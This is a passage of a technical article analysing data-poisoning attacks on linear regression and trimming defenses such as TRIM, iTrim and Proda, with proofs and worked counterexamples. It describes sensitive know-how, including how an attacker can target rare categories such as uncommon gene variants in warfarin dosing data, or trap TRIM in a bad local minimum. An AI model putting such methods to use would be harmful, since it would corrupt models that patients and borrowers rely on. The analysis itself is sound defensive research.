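The optimized changes roughly doubled the validation error and added about three times as much error as the best random ones. The advantage was smaller on the test data, which the attacker had not used. Computing gradients at five nearby points took 2.9 seconds and worked as well as using 101 points, which took 34 seconds. These are averages over five datasets. The convergence theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where no small change offers a first-order improvement, so a stronger attack may exist within the same budget.

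### How far gradient attacks are from the optimum

Comparisons with exact methods exist only for restricted problems. Li and colleagues found that gradient descent sometimes did worse than an exact method, but their comparison concerns one record and an objective other than MSE.

*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) examines another special case, in which a line predicts a value's position in a sorted list. In the paper's tests, a structured attack called Seg+E matched the global optimum in all 3,000 small cases, though rare counterexamples exist. This attacker has far fewer options than one who can write whole records, because there is only one feature and rank determines the responses.

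*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) comes closer to ordinary regression, with an availability attack on linear regression using the Diabetes dataset. It generally reports an attack as optimal only if the solver proved it within an hour. A heuristic that quickly finds strong attacks shortened these proofs considerably, but larger problems often remain intractable. For logistic regression, Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, ran a global solver 128 times for an hour each without proving any attack optimal. Even with their improved formulation, the upper bounds were 4.2% to 78.3% above the best attacks found.

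For the house, loan and health data, the gap between the gradient attack of Jagielski and colleagues and the true optimum is therefore unknown. Better local searches show that a gap exists in some cases, but they don't give an upper bound on it. The bound $\alpha r^2/4$ applies to OLS on the clean training data, but it becomes very loose with many features. If 50 features each have a weight of 0.1 and the intercept is zero, the clean model predicts 5 at one corner of the box. With $\alpha=0.25$, the bound then allows the MSE to rise by 1.56, far more than any of the attacks on these datasets achieved.

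## How trimming defends the fit and what its guarantee covers

Nobody knows how much damage the best possible attack would do on the house, loan and health data, so a defender would like a guarantee that holds whatever records the attacker adds. TRIM, the defense of Jagielski and colleagues, builds on a robust estimator from the 1980s and has such a guarantee. The guarantee covers most of the clean records but not necessarily all of them.

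### Least trimmed squares

Statisticians often measure a regression's robustness by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the records that someone must replace to make the fitted weights arbitrarily large. For OLS on $N$ records it is $1/N$, because one record is enough. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, reviewed earlier attempts to raise the breakdown point. Some used absolute residuals instead of squared ones, and others used Huber's loss, which grows more slowly than the square for large residuals. Neither succeeded, because one record with extreme features could still pull the fit toward itself.

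Rousseeuw kept the squares and changed the sum. The main proposal was to minimize the median squared residual. The same paper also defines least trimmed squares (LTS), which minimizes the sum of the $h$ smallest squared residuals:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i=1}^{h} r^2_{(i)}(\theta),\qquad r^2_{(1)}\le r^2_{(2)}\le\dots\le r^2_{(N)}.$$

This amounts to searching all subsets of $h$ records for the one that least squares fits best. The records outside that subset do not affect the result.

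Trimming in this way differs from fitting once and deleting the records with the largest residuals. Rousseeuw generated 30 good points near the line $y=x+2$, with $x$ between 1 and 4, and added a cluster of 20 bad points around (7, 2). OLS gave a slope of −0.47, Huber's method gave almost the same line, and the median method gave a slope of 0.97. The largest residuals from the OLS line belonged to good points, so deleting those points would have made the fit worse.

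LTS is hard to compute exactly because it has to find the subset of records that gives the lowest loss. With 467 clean records and 117 false ones, there are more than $10^{125}$ subsets of the right size. Some exact algorithms are faster than checking every subset, but the exponent in their running time grows with the number of features. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, note that the problem is hard in general even for linear regression.

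Practical programs use a shortcut called the concentration step, which *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) describes as the basic component of the FAST-LTS algorithm. The program fits a line to $h$ records, computes the residuals of all $N$ records, keeps the $h$ records with the smallest residuals and refits the line to them. Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013) added a LASSO penalty to the same procedure in *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets*. They used it on data from 59 cancer cell lines with 22,283 features.

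### The TRIM algorithm

TRIM, which appeared five years later, uses the same loop with OLS, ridge regression, LASSO or the elastic net as the fitting method. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that trimmed losses come from robust statistics. They describe their contribution as applying these losses to regularized regression under attack and showing that they work on real data.

The learner supplies the $N=n+p$ training records and the number $p$ of poisoning points. TRIM then works as follows:

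1. Choose $n$ of the $N$ records at random.
2. Fit the model to them.
3. Compute the residuals of all $N$ records from this model, and select the $n$ records with the smallest squared residuals.
4. Refit the model to the selected records and compute its loss on them. This is the trimmed loss.
5. If the trimmed loss is the same as in the previous round, stop and return the model. Otherwise go back to step 3.

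Because step 3 ranks every record, a clean record that TRIM drops in one round can return in the next.

The trimmed loss never rises. Let $I_k$ be the records selected in round $k$ and $\theta_k$ the model fitted to them. Then

$$\mathcal L(I_{k+1},\theta_{k+1})\;\le\;\mathcal L(I_{k+1},\theta_k)\;\le\;\mathcal L(I_k,\theta_k).$$

The left inequality holds because $\theta_{k+1}$ is the best model for the records in $I_{k+1}$. The right one holds because $I_{k+1}$ contains the $n$ records with the smallest squared residuals from $\theta_k$, and the penalty depends only on $\theta_k$. Each round therefore lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, and TRIM stops when it is unchanged. No subset can repeat while the loss keeps falling, and there are finitely many subsets, so the loop must end. Jagielski and colleagues give the same argument but mix up the indices in their printed inequalities, which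 Alfons and colleagues have right. In the 2018 experiments, TRIM needed a few dozen rounds at most.

In general, TRIM finds only a local minimum. When it stops, neither refitting the model to the selected records nor selecting different records for the current model can lower the loss. Unless two records tie for last place in the selection, no small change to the model can lower the loss either. A very different model might still have a much lower loss.

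The example with three patients shows how this can happen. Their body weights and doses are (0, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0.6), and the attacker adds the record (0, 1). TRIM must keep three of the four records. The three real patients are the best choice, with a trimmed loss of 0.005. But if the random start contains the false record and the two heavier patients, OLS gives the line $0.9-0.4x$, which misses these three records by at most 0.2 and the lightest patient by 0.8. TRIM therefore drops the lightest patient again and stops with a trimmed loss of 0.02. Its error on the three real patients is 0.23, compared with 0.065 for an undefended model fitted to all four records.

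### The error bound

The breakdown point is a poor guide to how accurate such a model is. Alfons and colleagues prove that trimmed regression with a LASSO penalty has a breakdown point of $(N-h+1)/N$, however many features there are. With $h=n$, an attacker would need $p+1$ false records to make the weights arbitrarily large. But when all records lie in the feasible box, a ridge or LASSO penalty keeps the weights bounded even without trimming, so a limit on the prediction error is more useful.

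Jagielski and colleagues answer it with a theorem about the global minimum of the trimmed loss. Let $D$ be the $n$ clean training records, $\theta^\star$ the model fitted to them alone, and $\hat\theta$ the model that minimizes the trimmed loss over all subsets of $n$ records. If $\alpha<1$, there is a set $D'$ of $(1-\alpha)n$ clean records for which

$$\text{MSE}(D',\hat\theta)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathcal L(D,\theta^\star).$$

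The proof starts from the fact that the clean records are one of the subsets of size $n$, so the minimum trimmed loss cannot exceed $\mathcal L(D,\theta^\star)$. The subset that achieves the minimum contains at most $p=\alpha n$ false records, so it contains at least $(1-\alpha)n$ clean ones. Let $D'$ be any $(1-\alpha)n$ of these clean records. Their squared residuals sum to no more than those of the whole subset, which sum to at most $n\,\mathcal L(D,\theta^\star)$. Dividing by $(1-\alpha)n$ gives the bound.

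This argument requires no assumptions about how the attacker chose the false records or how the features are distributed. Earlier guarantees for robust regression needed such assumptions, for example that the features are uncorrelated or come from a thin-tailed distribution.

Jagielski and colleagues point out that the factor $1/(1-\alpha)$ is at most 1.25 when $\alpha$ is 0.2 or less. Their experiments go up to a poisoning rate of 20%, where $\alpha$ is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33. In terms of the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$, the factor is $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. It is 1.04 at a rate of 4% and 2 at a rate of one third, and it grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches one half.

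The theorem does not apply to a local minimum. In the patient example, $\alpha$ is 1/3, so the global minimizer must fit two of the three real patients with an MSE of at most 0.0075. The model TRIM got stuck on has an MSE of 0.025 on the two patients it fits best.

For ridge regression, LASSO and the elastic net, $\mathcal L(D,\theta^\star)$ also includes the penalty, which loosens the bound. Jagielski and colleagues say they know of no way for an attacker to exploit this.

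### The records that the bound leaves out

A more serious limitation is that the bound covers only $(1-\alpha)n$ of the clean records, which leaves out a quarter of them at a poisoning rate of 20%. The covered subset, $D'$, consists of clean records that the poisoned fit kept, and the attacker can influence which ones those are. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the omission hardly matters because, when $\alpha$ is small, the MSE on $D'$ should be close to the MSE on all the clean data for any model and any subset. That argument would be reasonable if $D'$ were drawn at random.

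A small example shows how badly the argument can fail. The model has a slope but no constant or penalty. Of the 100 clean records, 80 are at (0, 0) and 20 have $x=1$, 10 with a response of 0.9 and 10 with a response of 1.1. The attacker adds 20 records at (1, −1), so $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the trimmed loss covers 100 of the 120 records.

| Fit | Slope | MSE on all clean records |
|---|---|---|
| Clean records only | 1 | 0.002 |
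| All 120 records, no defense | 0 | 0.202 |
| Global minimum of the trimmed loss | −1 | 0.802 |

A slope of −1 fits the 80 records at the origin and the 20 false ones exactly, and it is the only slope with a trimmed loss of zero. The theorem still holds, since the 80 records at the origin can serve as $D'$, where the MSE is 0, below the allowed 0.0025. But the MSE on all the clean records is 401 times that of the clean model, and about four times what it would be without a defense.

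The true slope is a local minimum here, with a trimmed loss of 0.002, so TRIM may find it from a favorable start. But running TRIM many times and keeping the result with the lowest trimmed loss would favor the attacker's slope, even though this is a sensible precaution in most cases.

The example also works without responses of −1. If the model has a constant, rescaling all the responses to run from 0 to 1 puts every record in the feasible box. The clean records then have responses of 0.48, 0.90 and 1, and the false ones have 0. Rescaling divides all squared errors by 4.41, so trimming raises the MSE from 0.0005 to 0.182.

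A learner who clips predictions to the range from 0 to 1 gets a guarantee for all the clean training records. The records in $D'$ contribute at most $n\,\mathcal L(D,\theta^\star)$ to the sum of squared errors, and each of the other $\alpha n$ clean records contributes at most 1. The MSE of the global minimizer on the clean training data is therefore at most $\mathcal L(D,\theta^\star)+\alpha$. This guarantee is weak, because with $\alpha=0.25$ it allows an MSE above 0.25, which is worse than predicting 0.5 for every record. But it cannot be improved much without further assumptions, because the rescaled example reaches an MSE of 0.182 when the bound is about 0.2.

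### Rare categories

The feature in this example behaves like a one-hot column for a category that contains 20% of the clean records. The other 80% contain no information about the category's weight, so the attacker only has to outweigh the 20 records in the category.

The same attack works on any category with no more than $p$ clean records, if the model has no penalty. If the category has $m$ clean records, the attacker adds $m$ identical false records to it and puts any remaining ones elsewhere. The trimmed loss can then exclude the $m$ real records instead of the $m$ false ones. Because the category has its own weight, the model can fit the identical false records exactly without changing its predictions for anyone outside the category. The real records usually have some scatter, so excluding them gives a lower trimmed loss than keeping the clean data.

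At the 20% poisoning rate in the 2018 experiments, this would put at risk any category with up to 117 of the roughly 467 clean training records. One-hot encoding turned the 81 features of the house data into 275 columns, and many of the categories probably have far fewer than 117 records. The warfarin data include patients' variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, and an attacker could target carriers of an uncommon variant. If these carriers make up 2% of patients, predicting a very wrong dose for all of them adds at most 0.02 to the MSE when predictions lie between 0 and 1, so the average error could understate the harm to them.

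Trimming can also neglect a rare category when there is no attack. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* warns that standard robust methods may ignore a feature that is 0 for 90% of the records and 1 for 10%. If a learner trimmed the 100 clean records in the example to 80, every slope would have a trimmed loss of zero, because 80 of the records lie at the origin.

Theorems about trimming usually have conditions that exclude such data. Rousseeuw sets aside records whose features are all zero and assumes that at most half of the remaining records lie on any one vertical hyperplane. In the example, the line $x=0$ is such a hyperplane, and it holds 80 of the 120 records.

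The breakdown result also assumes that the features are in general position, which roughly means that no unusually large group of records lines up in the feature space. Continuous measurements satisfy this with probability 1, but one-hot columns do not. *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026) notes that its method still runs on data not quite in general position, but without the guarantee of the stated breakdown value. Shen and Sanghavi prove a stronger result than the 2018 bound by assuming that every large subset of the records determines all the weights well, a condition that a rare category violates.

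### TRIM compared with older defenses

In experiments, TRIM did far better than the bound guarantees. Jagielski and colleagues tested it against OptP, their strongest gradient attack, on the health, loan and house data. They report that TRIM's MSE was within 1% of the unpoisoned model's for both ridge regression and LASSO. The one exception they mention is LASSO on the house data, where TRIM's MSE was 6.42% lower.

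That exception also shows that TRIM kept some false records and dropped an equal number of clean ones. If it had kept exactly the $n$ clean records, it would have produced the same model as training on clean data with the same penalty. The false records it kept did little harm.

They compared TRIM with four other methods:

- **Huber regression** uses Huber's loss in place of squared error. They tried five values for the threshold at which a residual counts as large and used the best.
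- **RANSAC** fits a model to a random sample and counts how many records lie far from it. If there are too many, it tries another sample. They tried five sample sizes, from 25 up to the number of clean records, and kept the one with the lowest MSE.
- **RONI** (Reject On Negative Impact), which comes from work on spam filters, trains the model with and without each record and rejects the record if it makes predictions on a small validation sample much worse.
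- **The method of Chen and colleagues** measures how strongly each feature is related to the response with a calculation that resists outliers, and uses only the strongest features. They tried between one and nine.

The table gives the MSE for ridge regression on the house data as a multiple of the unpoisoned model's MSE, along with average running times:

| Defense | MSE, multiple of clean | Seconds, house | Seconds, health |
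|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | – | – |
| Huber regression | about 198 | 7.86 | 0.37 |
| RANSAC | 4.7 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| RONI | 71 | 15.69 | 14.80 |
| Chen and colleagues | – | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| TRIM | about 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The figures for Huber regression and RONI combine two results that Jagielski and colleagues report separately. The attack alone multiplied the MSE by 60.22. Adding Huber regression multiplied it by a further 3.28, and adding RONI instead raised it by 18.11%.

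In the paper's summary, TRIM improves on Huber regression by a factor of 1,295, on RANSAC by 75 and on RONI by 71. The RONI figure matches the table, but the other two must come from different experiments. The attack never raised an undefended model's MSE by more than a factor of 155.7, so in the worst case Huber regression must have done roughly eight times as badly as no defense.

The method of Chen and colleagues performed so erratically that Jagielski and colleagues left it out of their graphs. Its MSE was up to 63,087 times that of the undefended model. The method assumes that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Robust rescaling can equalize the variances, but the columns of a one-hot feature are correlated by construction.

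RONI fails because it examines one record at a time. If 117 false records all pull the fit in the same direction, removing one of them reduces the shift by a little under 1%. That change is hard to detect on a validation sample of 50 records, some of which may also be poisoned.

RANSAC needs a sample with few or no false records. At a poisoning rate of 20%, fewer than 1 in 250 samples of 25 records have no false records, and 25 records are far too few to determine 275 weights. The chance that a sample of 275 records has no false records is below $10^{-26}$.

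The comparison favored TRIM because Jagielski and colleagues gave it the exact number of poisoning points. Müller and colleagues criticize this as relying on an oracle, since a real defender would not know the number. RANSAC received similar help, because it accepted a model only if there were fewer outliers than poisoning points. Huber regression has no setting that could use this information.

OptP was also not designed to get past TRIM. It maximizes the error of an undefended model, and it tends to push the responses to the far end of the range. TRIM can easily remove such records once its fit is close to the true one. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues observe that defenses that reject extreme values can detect the 2018 attacks, and their own, less conspicuous poison gets past TRIM.

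### Why Huber regression fails here but resists Flip

On the warfarin data, the Flip attack raised Huber regression's mean absolute error only from 8.40 to 8.46. Against OptP on the house data, Huber regression performed worse than no defense.

Leverage explains the failure of the older methods better than the reason Jagielski and colleagues give, which is that the poisoning points resemble the training data. Resemblance cannot be the whole explanation, because Flip's records keep the features of real records and so resemble the training data more closely.

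Huber's loss with threshold $k$ is

$$\rho(r)=\begin{cases} r^2 & \text{if } |r|\le k,\\ 2k|r|-k^2 & \text{if } |r|>k.\end{cases}$$

A record's pull on a least-squares fit is $r\,x$, its residual times its features. Huber's loss caps the size of the residual in this product at $k$ but does not limit $x$.

The earlier one-feature example shows the consequences. The 100 clean points, at $x=\pm1$, now lie exactly on the line. The 10 false points share one value of $x$ and lie 4 above the line. The Huber threshold is 0.5.

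| Position of the false points | Their residual after OLS | Slope shift, OLS | Slope shift, Huber |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ | 3.64 | 0.364 | 0.050 |
| $x=3.2$ | 1.98 | 0.632 | 0.160 |
| $x=10$ | 0.36 | 0.364 | 0.364 |

At $x=1$, the false points have ordinary features, like Flip's records, and Huber's loss removes most of their effect. At $x=10$, they pull the line so close that their residuals fall below the threshold. Huber's loss then treats them as squared error does and gives no protection.

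Huber regression can do slightly worse than OLS. With the false points at $x=11$ and a threshold of 0.2, the clean points have residuals above the threshold, so the loss limits their influence rather than that of the false points. The slope shifts by 0.347, compared with 0.336 for OLS. This difference is too small to explain the factor of 3.28 on the house data. Overfitting may explain part of that factor, since Jagielski and colleagues mention tuning only the threshold, and a model with 275 features and about 467 clean records depends heavily on its penalty.

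A feature value can lie 10 standard deviations from the average and still be inside the feasible box. This can't happen for a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, but it can for a one-hot column. If the column equals 1 for only 1% of the records, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so a record in that category lies about 10 standard deviations out. An attacker can therefore get plenty of leverage from data with many rare categories without using any unusual values.

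Leverage does not change the least trimmed squares solution in this example. Wherever the attacker puts the 10 points, the true line fits the other 100 records perfectly, so it has the lowest trimmed loss. But TRIM's loop may fail to find that line. At $x=1$ or $x=3.2$, the false points have larger residuals than the clean ones even after an ordinary fit to all the data, so TRIM discards them at once. At $x=20$, an ordinary fit leaves the false points with residuals of 0.10 and the clean points with 0.20, so TRIM would keep all 10 false points and discard 10 clean ones. Any starting set with at least five false points leads to this result, and a random choice of 100 of the 110 records almost always includes that many.

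## Choosing how many points to trim and where to start

A defender who uses TRIM has to guess how many points to trim. Even if the guess is right, TRIM can keep all of the poisoned points when it starts from a bad subset.

### The cost of a wrong guess

Müller and colleagues used Flip to poison the warfarin, loan and house data with $\alpha=0.04$, then ran TRIM with assumed ratios from 0 to 0.10. Test error was lowest when the assumed ratio was correct. Lower ratios left poison in the training set, and higher ones discarded useful clean records.

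*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* reports similar harm from underestimating the poisoning rate when using its own trimming defense, Proda, against the Nopt attack. With 20% poisoning on the house data, the MSE was 0.075 when the defender assumed 10% and 0.005 when the defender assumed 20%. The clean model's MSE was 0.03 and the undefended model's was 0.10.

The paper recommends always assuming 20% poisoning, since it finds that a high guess only adds computing time. But its MSEs apparently cover only the points that the defense kept, and discarding clean points with large errors automatically lowers that MSE. Müller and colleagues measured the error on separate test data and found that high guesses increased it.

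Statisticians often accept that harm in exchange for protection against outliers. According to *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers*, a typical choice in least trimmed squares is to keep 75% of the points, which protects the fit against up to 25% outliers.

### How iTrim estimates the number

Müller and colleagues propose a defense called iTrim, which runs TRIM repeatedly and chooses the ratio from the results. Cross-validation is unreliable on poisoned data, so iTrim uses the training loss instead:

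1. Choose a maximum ratio and a number of runs, and space the candidate ratios evenly from 0 to the maximum.
2. Run TRIM with each candidate, and record the training loss on the points it keeps.
3. Find the first candidate whose loss differs from the previous candidate's by less than a threshold $t$.
4. Return TRIM's result for that candidate.

The loss should fall steeply while TRIM is still removing poison and slowly once only clean points remain. On the warfarin data with $\alpha=0.04$, the training loss fell by several orders of magnitude as the candidate ratio rose from 0 to the true value of 0.04, then almost leveled off.

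As printed, the rule overshoots the kink by one step. If candidates are 0.02 apart and the kink is at 0.04, the loss at 0.04 is still far below the loss at 0.02, so the first small difference appears at 0.06. The rule also can't choose 0, because there is no earlier candidate to compare it with, so iTrim always discards some clean data when there is no poison. A finer grid would reduce both errors.

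The main test used Flip on 26 datasets and seven types of model, with true poisoning ratios from 0 to 0.10. TRIM assumed a ratio of 0.14 throughout, and iTrim searched up to 0.14. Both defenses worked, but iTrim had lower test error. The gap narrowed as the true ratio approached 0.14. This shows that iTrim beats TRIM when TRIM's assumed ratio is deliberately high, which is a fairly weak baseline. A run took 1.6 minutes on average.

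On the warfarin data with 2% poison, iTrim removed nearly all the damage. Across the seven models, the mean absolute error was between 0.98 and 1.03 times the clean error. iTrim also reduced the median fall in acceptable doses from 21% to zero.

### When the kink disappears

Discarding one more poisoning point lowers the summed loss by roughly the square of that point's residual. Once the poisoning points are gone, TRIM discards the clean points with the largest residuals. A plot of the loss against the number of points trimmed shows a visible kink at this change only if the poisoning points' squared residuals are much larger than those of these clean points.

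Suppose the clean residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The 2% largest in absolute value have an average square of about 0.072. A poisoning point with a residual of 0.8, typical of Flip, has a squared residual of 0.64, about nine times as large, and produces a sharp kink. At a residual of 0.27, the square is 0.073 and the kink disappears. An attacker could also give the poisoning points a range of residuals so that the loss falls gradually.

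*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* describes an attack for which one would expect no kink. The attacker puts false values right next to real ones, so they are not outliers, and the paper notes that Huber regression and RANSAC have trouble with them.

The threshold can also fail on noisy data that contain no poison. Müller and colleagues use $t=0.001$ for data scaled from 0 to 1. With six runs up to a ratio of 0.14, the candidate ratios are 0.028 apart. If the clean residuals are normally distributed, the first step discards 2.7% of the points and lowers the training MSE by about 16%. That drop exceeds the threshold whenever the clean MSE is above 0.006, and iTrim then moves to a higher ratio. Above a clean MSE of about 0.02, every step exceeds the threshold and the rule selects no ratio.

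Most models in the 26-dataset test had a clean MSE of around 0.003, so the threshold suited them. The clean MSEs in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* are higher, from 0.015 to 0.038, because its defense tests use only a few features.

Müller and colleagues say that thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.05 perform about equally well, but the upper end of that range is hard to believe. If no residual is larger than 1, discarding 2.7% of the points lowers the average squared residual by at most about 0.03, apart from the effect of refitting. A threshold of 0.05 would therefore nearly always stop iTrim at a ratio of 0.028, leaving most of the poison in place when the true ratio is 0.10.

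### Can any method do without the number?

*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a general method, with a guarantee, for when the poisoning rate is unknown. It requires an algorithm that takes an assumed upper limit $u$ on the poisoning rate and returns an estimate within a known distance $f(u)$ of the truth whenever the limit is correct. The user runs the algorithm for a range of limits and selects the smallest $u$ whose estimate lies within $f(u)+f(u')$ of the estimate for every larger limit $u'$.

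If the true rate $\varepsilon$ is among the limits tried, its estimate passes this test, because it and the estimates for all larger limits are close to the truth. The selected $u$ is therefore no larger than $\varepsilon$. The estimate for $u$ is within $f(u)+f(\varepsilon)$ of the estimate for $\varepsilon$, which is within $f(\varepsilon)$ of the truth, so the total error is at most $3f(\varepsilon)$.

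The method compares fitted estimates, whereas iTrim compares training losses. It can't be applied directly to TRIM because TRIM's bound limits the prediction error on some of the clean records, not the distance between the fitted and true weights. Jain and colleagues leave regression as an open problem.

They also prove that no such guarantee is possible for estimating a mean when both the poisoning rate and the spread of the clean data are unknown. Suppose 90% of the values in a large sample are 0 and 10% are 21. The sample may be clean, with a true mean of 2.1, or the clean values may all be 0 and an attacker may have added the 21s. The data are the same in both cases. Regression has the same problem, because a regression with only a constant term estimates a mean. iTrim's fixed threshold avoids this problem only by assuming, in effect, that the clean data have little noise.

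### How a bad start captures the fit

Knowing the exact number does not help if TRIM starts in the wrong place. Take a model with a slope but no constant, and $n$ clean points at $x=1$ or $x=-1$ that lie exactly on a line of slope 1. The attacker adds $p$ points at $(k,-k)$, which lie on a line of slope −1. OLS on all the points gives the slope

$$w=\frac{n-pk^2}{n+pk^2}.$$

The clean points then have residuals of size $1-w$ and the poisoning points have residuals of size $k(1+w)$:

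$$1-w=\frac{2pk^2}{n+pk^2},\qquad k(1+w)=\frac{2nk}{n+pk^2}.$$

The poisoning points have smaller residuals than the clean points when $pk>n$, or equivalently $\alpha>1/k$. TRIM then keeps all the poisoning points and discards $p$ clean ones. Refitting moves the line even closer to the poisoning points, so TRIM keeps them in later rounds too.

With $k=5$, the poison captures the fit when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.2. The table compares two attacks on a training set of 100 points, with TRIM starting from the fit to all of them:

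| | 10 poisoning points | 20 poisoning points |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Slope of the fit to all points | −0.47 | −0.72 |
| Size of clean residuals | 1.47 | 1.72 |
| Size of poison residuals | 2.65 | 1.38 |
| Points TRIM keeps | 90 clean | 60 clean, 20 poisoned |
| Final slope | 1 | −0.79 |
| MSE on the clean points | 0 | 3.19 |

In the second case, TRIM stops with a trimmed loss of 2.68, although a slope of 1 would give a trimmed loss of zero. On the clean points, the defended model does slightly worse than the undefended one, which has an MSE of 2.97. Trimming more points for safety increases the damage. If TRIM keeps only 50 points, they include all 20 false ones, and the slope falls to −0.89.

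iTrim would not notice the problem either. The training loss is 2.76 with no trimming, 2.68 with the correct number and 2.60 if TRIM discards 10 more points, so there is no kink at the true ratio.

TRIM normally starts from a random subset of $n$ points, here 80 of the 100. It recovers the true slope if that subset contains at most 13 of the 20 poisoning points, which happens about 6% of the time. With 10,000 points and the same poisoning rate, this would practically never happen, because the share of poisoning points in such a large random subset is almost always close to 20%.

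TRIM works better when it starts from a much smaller subset. One point is enough to determine the slope, and 80% of the points are clean. If TRIM starts from ten single points in turn and keeps the result with the lowest trimmed loss, it fails only when all ten are poisoned, which has a probability of about one in 10 million.

### Proda and the number of subsets

Proda applies this idea to several features:

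1. Draw $K$ random subsets of $m$ points each.
2. Fit a regression to each subset.
3. For each fit, find the $n$ points with the smallest residuals, and refit the model to them.
4. Return the $n$ points with the lowest MSE after refitting.

The aim is for at least one subset to be free of poison. A random point is clean with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so a subset of $m$ points is clean with probability of about $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The chance that all $K$ subsets contain poison is $\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^m\bigr)^K$. To bring this down to a failure probability $\delta$, Proda needs

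$$K\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^m\bigr)}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{(1-\varepsilon)^m}.$$

The paper uses $\delta=10^{-5}$. At a poisoning rate of 20%, this gives:

| Points per subset | Chance that a subset is clean | Subsets needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26% | 38 |
| 16 | 2.8% | 404 |
| 50 | 0.0014% | about 800,000 |
| 90 | $1.9\times10^{-9}$ | about 6 billion |
| 276 | $1.8\times10^{-27}$ | about $6\times10^{27}$ |

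The formula assumes independent draws, but Proda draws without replacement. If 75 of the 375 points are poisoned, it would therefore need about 2 million subsets of 50 points.

OLS needs at least as many points as fitted parameters, which means more points than features. The last two rows of the table use the minimum number of points for the full loan data, with 89 features, and the full house data, with 275. Each additional feature multiplies the number of subsets by 1.25, so Proda's running time grows exponentially with the number of features. It is logarithmic only in the failure probability, although *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* says that Proda runs in logarithmic time.

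The paper's defense tests avoided this problem because they used only the first five features of the house data, four of the loan data, three of the warfarin data and eight of the bike-sharing data. The paper attributes this restriction to computational limitations.

The smallest possible subset is often too small, because it can give a poor fit even when it is clean. *Inconsistency of Resampling Algorithms for High Breakdown Regression Estimators* (Hawkins and Olive, 2002) derives the error for independent, normally distributed features. When a model with $q$ parameters is fitted to $m$ clean points, the squared distance between the fitted and true parameters averages $q/(m-q-1)$ times the noise variance. With six parameters, this equals the noise variance for 13 points and 0.14 times the noise variance for 50. But increasing the subset size from 6 to 13 points raises the number of subsets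 to draw from 38 to 204.

### Proda compared with TRIM

The experiments don't support the abstract's claim that Proda significantly improves on TRIM. With small subsets, Proda's MSE was higher than TRIM's on three of the four datasets and the same on the bike-sharing data. The gap closed as the subsets grew, and with 50 points per subset, the two were indistinguishable on the house, warfarin and bike-sharing data at every poisoning rate tested.

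These MSEs are weak evidence about accuracy on new data, but they do measure how well each defense minimizes the trimmed loss, and TRIM did at least as well from an ordinary start. Neither Nopt nor the 2018 attack was designed to trap TRIM in a local minimum, so the tests omit the case where Proda's many starts should help most.

The paper compares Proda's running time with a worst case in which TRIM visits every possible subset of the data. TRIM can't take longer than that, but the paper gives no example where it comes close. The paper's average times are 0.021 seconds for TRIM and, for Proda, 0.037 seconds with 6 points per subset and 807 seconds with 50. These times are calculated from iteration counts, not measured. The text gives the assumed speed as 1,000 iterations per microsecond, but the times correspond to 1,000 per second.

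### Multiple starts

Statisticians had been starting from many small subsets of the data for decades before Proda. Hawkins and Olive trace the formula for the number of subsets to a 1987 textbook. FAST-LTS, from Rousseeuw and Van Driessen's *Computing LTS Regression for Large Data Sets*, resembles Proda but saves computation by dropping poor starts early. *A practical approximation algorithm for the LTS estimator* (Mount, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2016) explains that FAST-LTS fits each start exactly to as many points as there are parameters, applies a few trimming steps, and continues to convergence only with the best results. The Python package robpy uses 500 starts by default, with two trimming steps each, and keeps the best 10.

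Hawkins and Olive calculate that, for a model with 20 parameters, 500 starts have at least an 80% chance of including one without outliers if no more than 24% of the data are outliers. That limit falls to 11% with 50 parameters, and the same formula gives about 2% for the house model, which has 276.

A clean start is sometimes unnecessary, though, because trimming can recover from a contaminated one. Hawkins and Olive simulated 1,000 points, 400 of them outliers, with 50 features in 21 arrangements. A random minimal subset of such data has less than a one in 200 billion chance of being clean. The best of 10,000 random fits without trimming steps never identified half of the outliers, but the best of 100 starts with trimming steps identified at least half in 17 of the arrangements.

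In the other four arrangements, it found 2% or fewer. In all four, outliers at high-leverage points pulled the fit in a consistent direction, as an optimizing attacker tries to do. In one of them, a fit that accommodated the outliers had a lower trimmed loss than the fit to the clean points, so the failure did not come from the search. Trimming with multiple starts may therefore look more reliable in tests with random outliers than it would be against poison.

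Hawkins and Olive suggest taking leverage into account when choosing starts. Their X-cluster method groups the points by their features, fits a line to each group by minimizing absolute residuals, and uses these lines as starts for trimming. In the capture example, a group containing only points at $x=\pm1$ gives the true slope at once. Minimizing absolute residuals over the whole dataset would not help, because it gives a slope of −1 whenever $\alpha>1/k$, which is also when TRIM fails.

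X-cluster succeeded in three of the four arrangements where random starts had failed. Each start took about four minutes on a 450 MHz processor. Hawkins and Olive warn that the method will probably fail if the features take only a few distinct combinations of values, because a group of nearly identical points does not determine a slope. Data with many categorical features could cause a similar problem.

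Mount and colleagues prove how many random starts are enough even without trimming steps. If the best trimmed fit keeps a share $h/N$ of the points and has $q$ parameters, then

$$4\left(\frac{2N}{h}\right)^{q}\ln\frac1\delta$$

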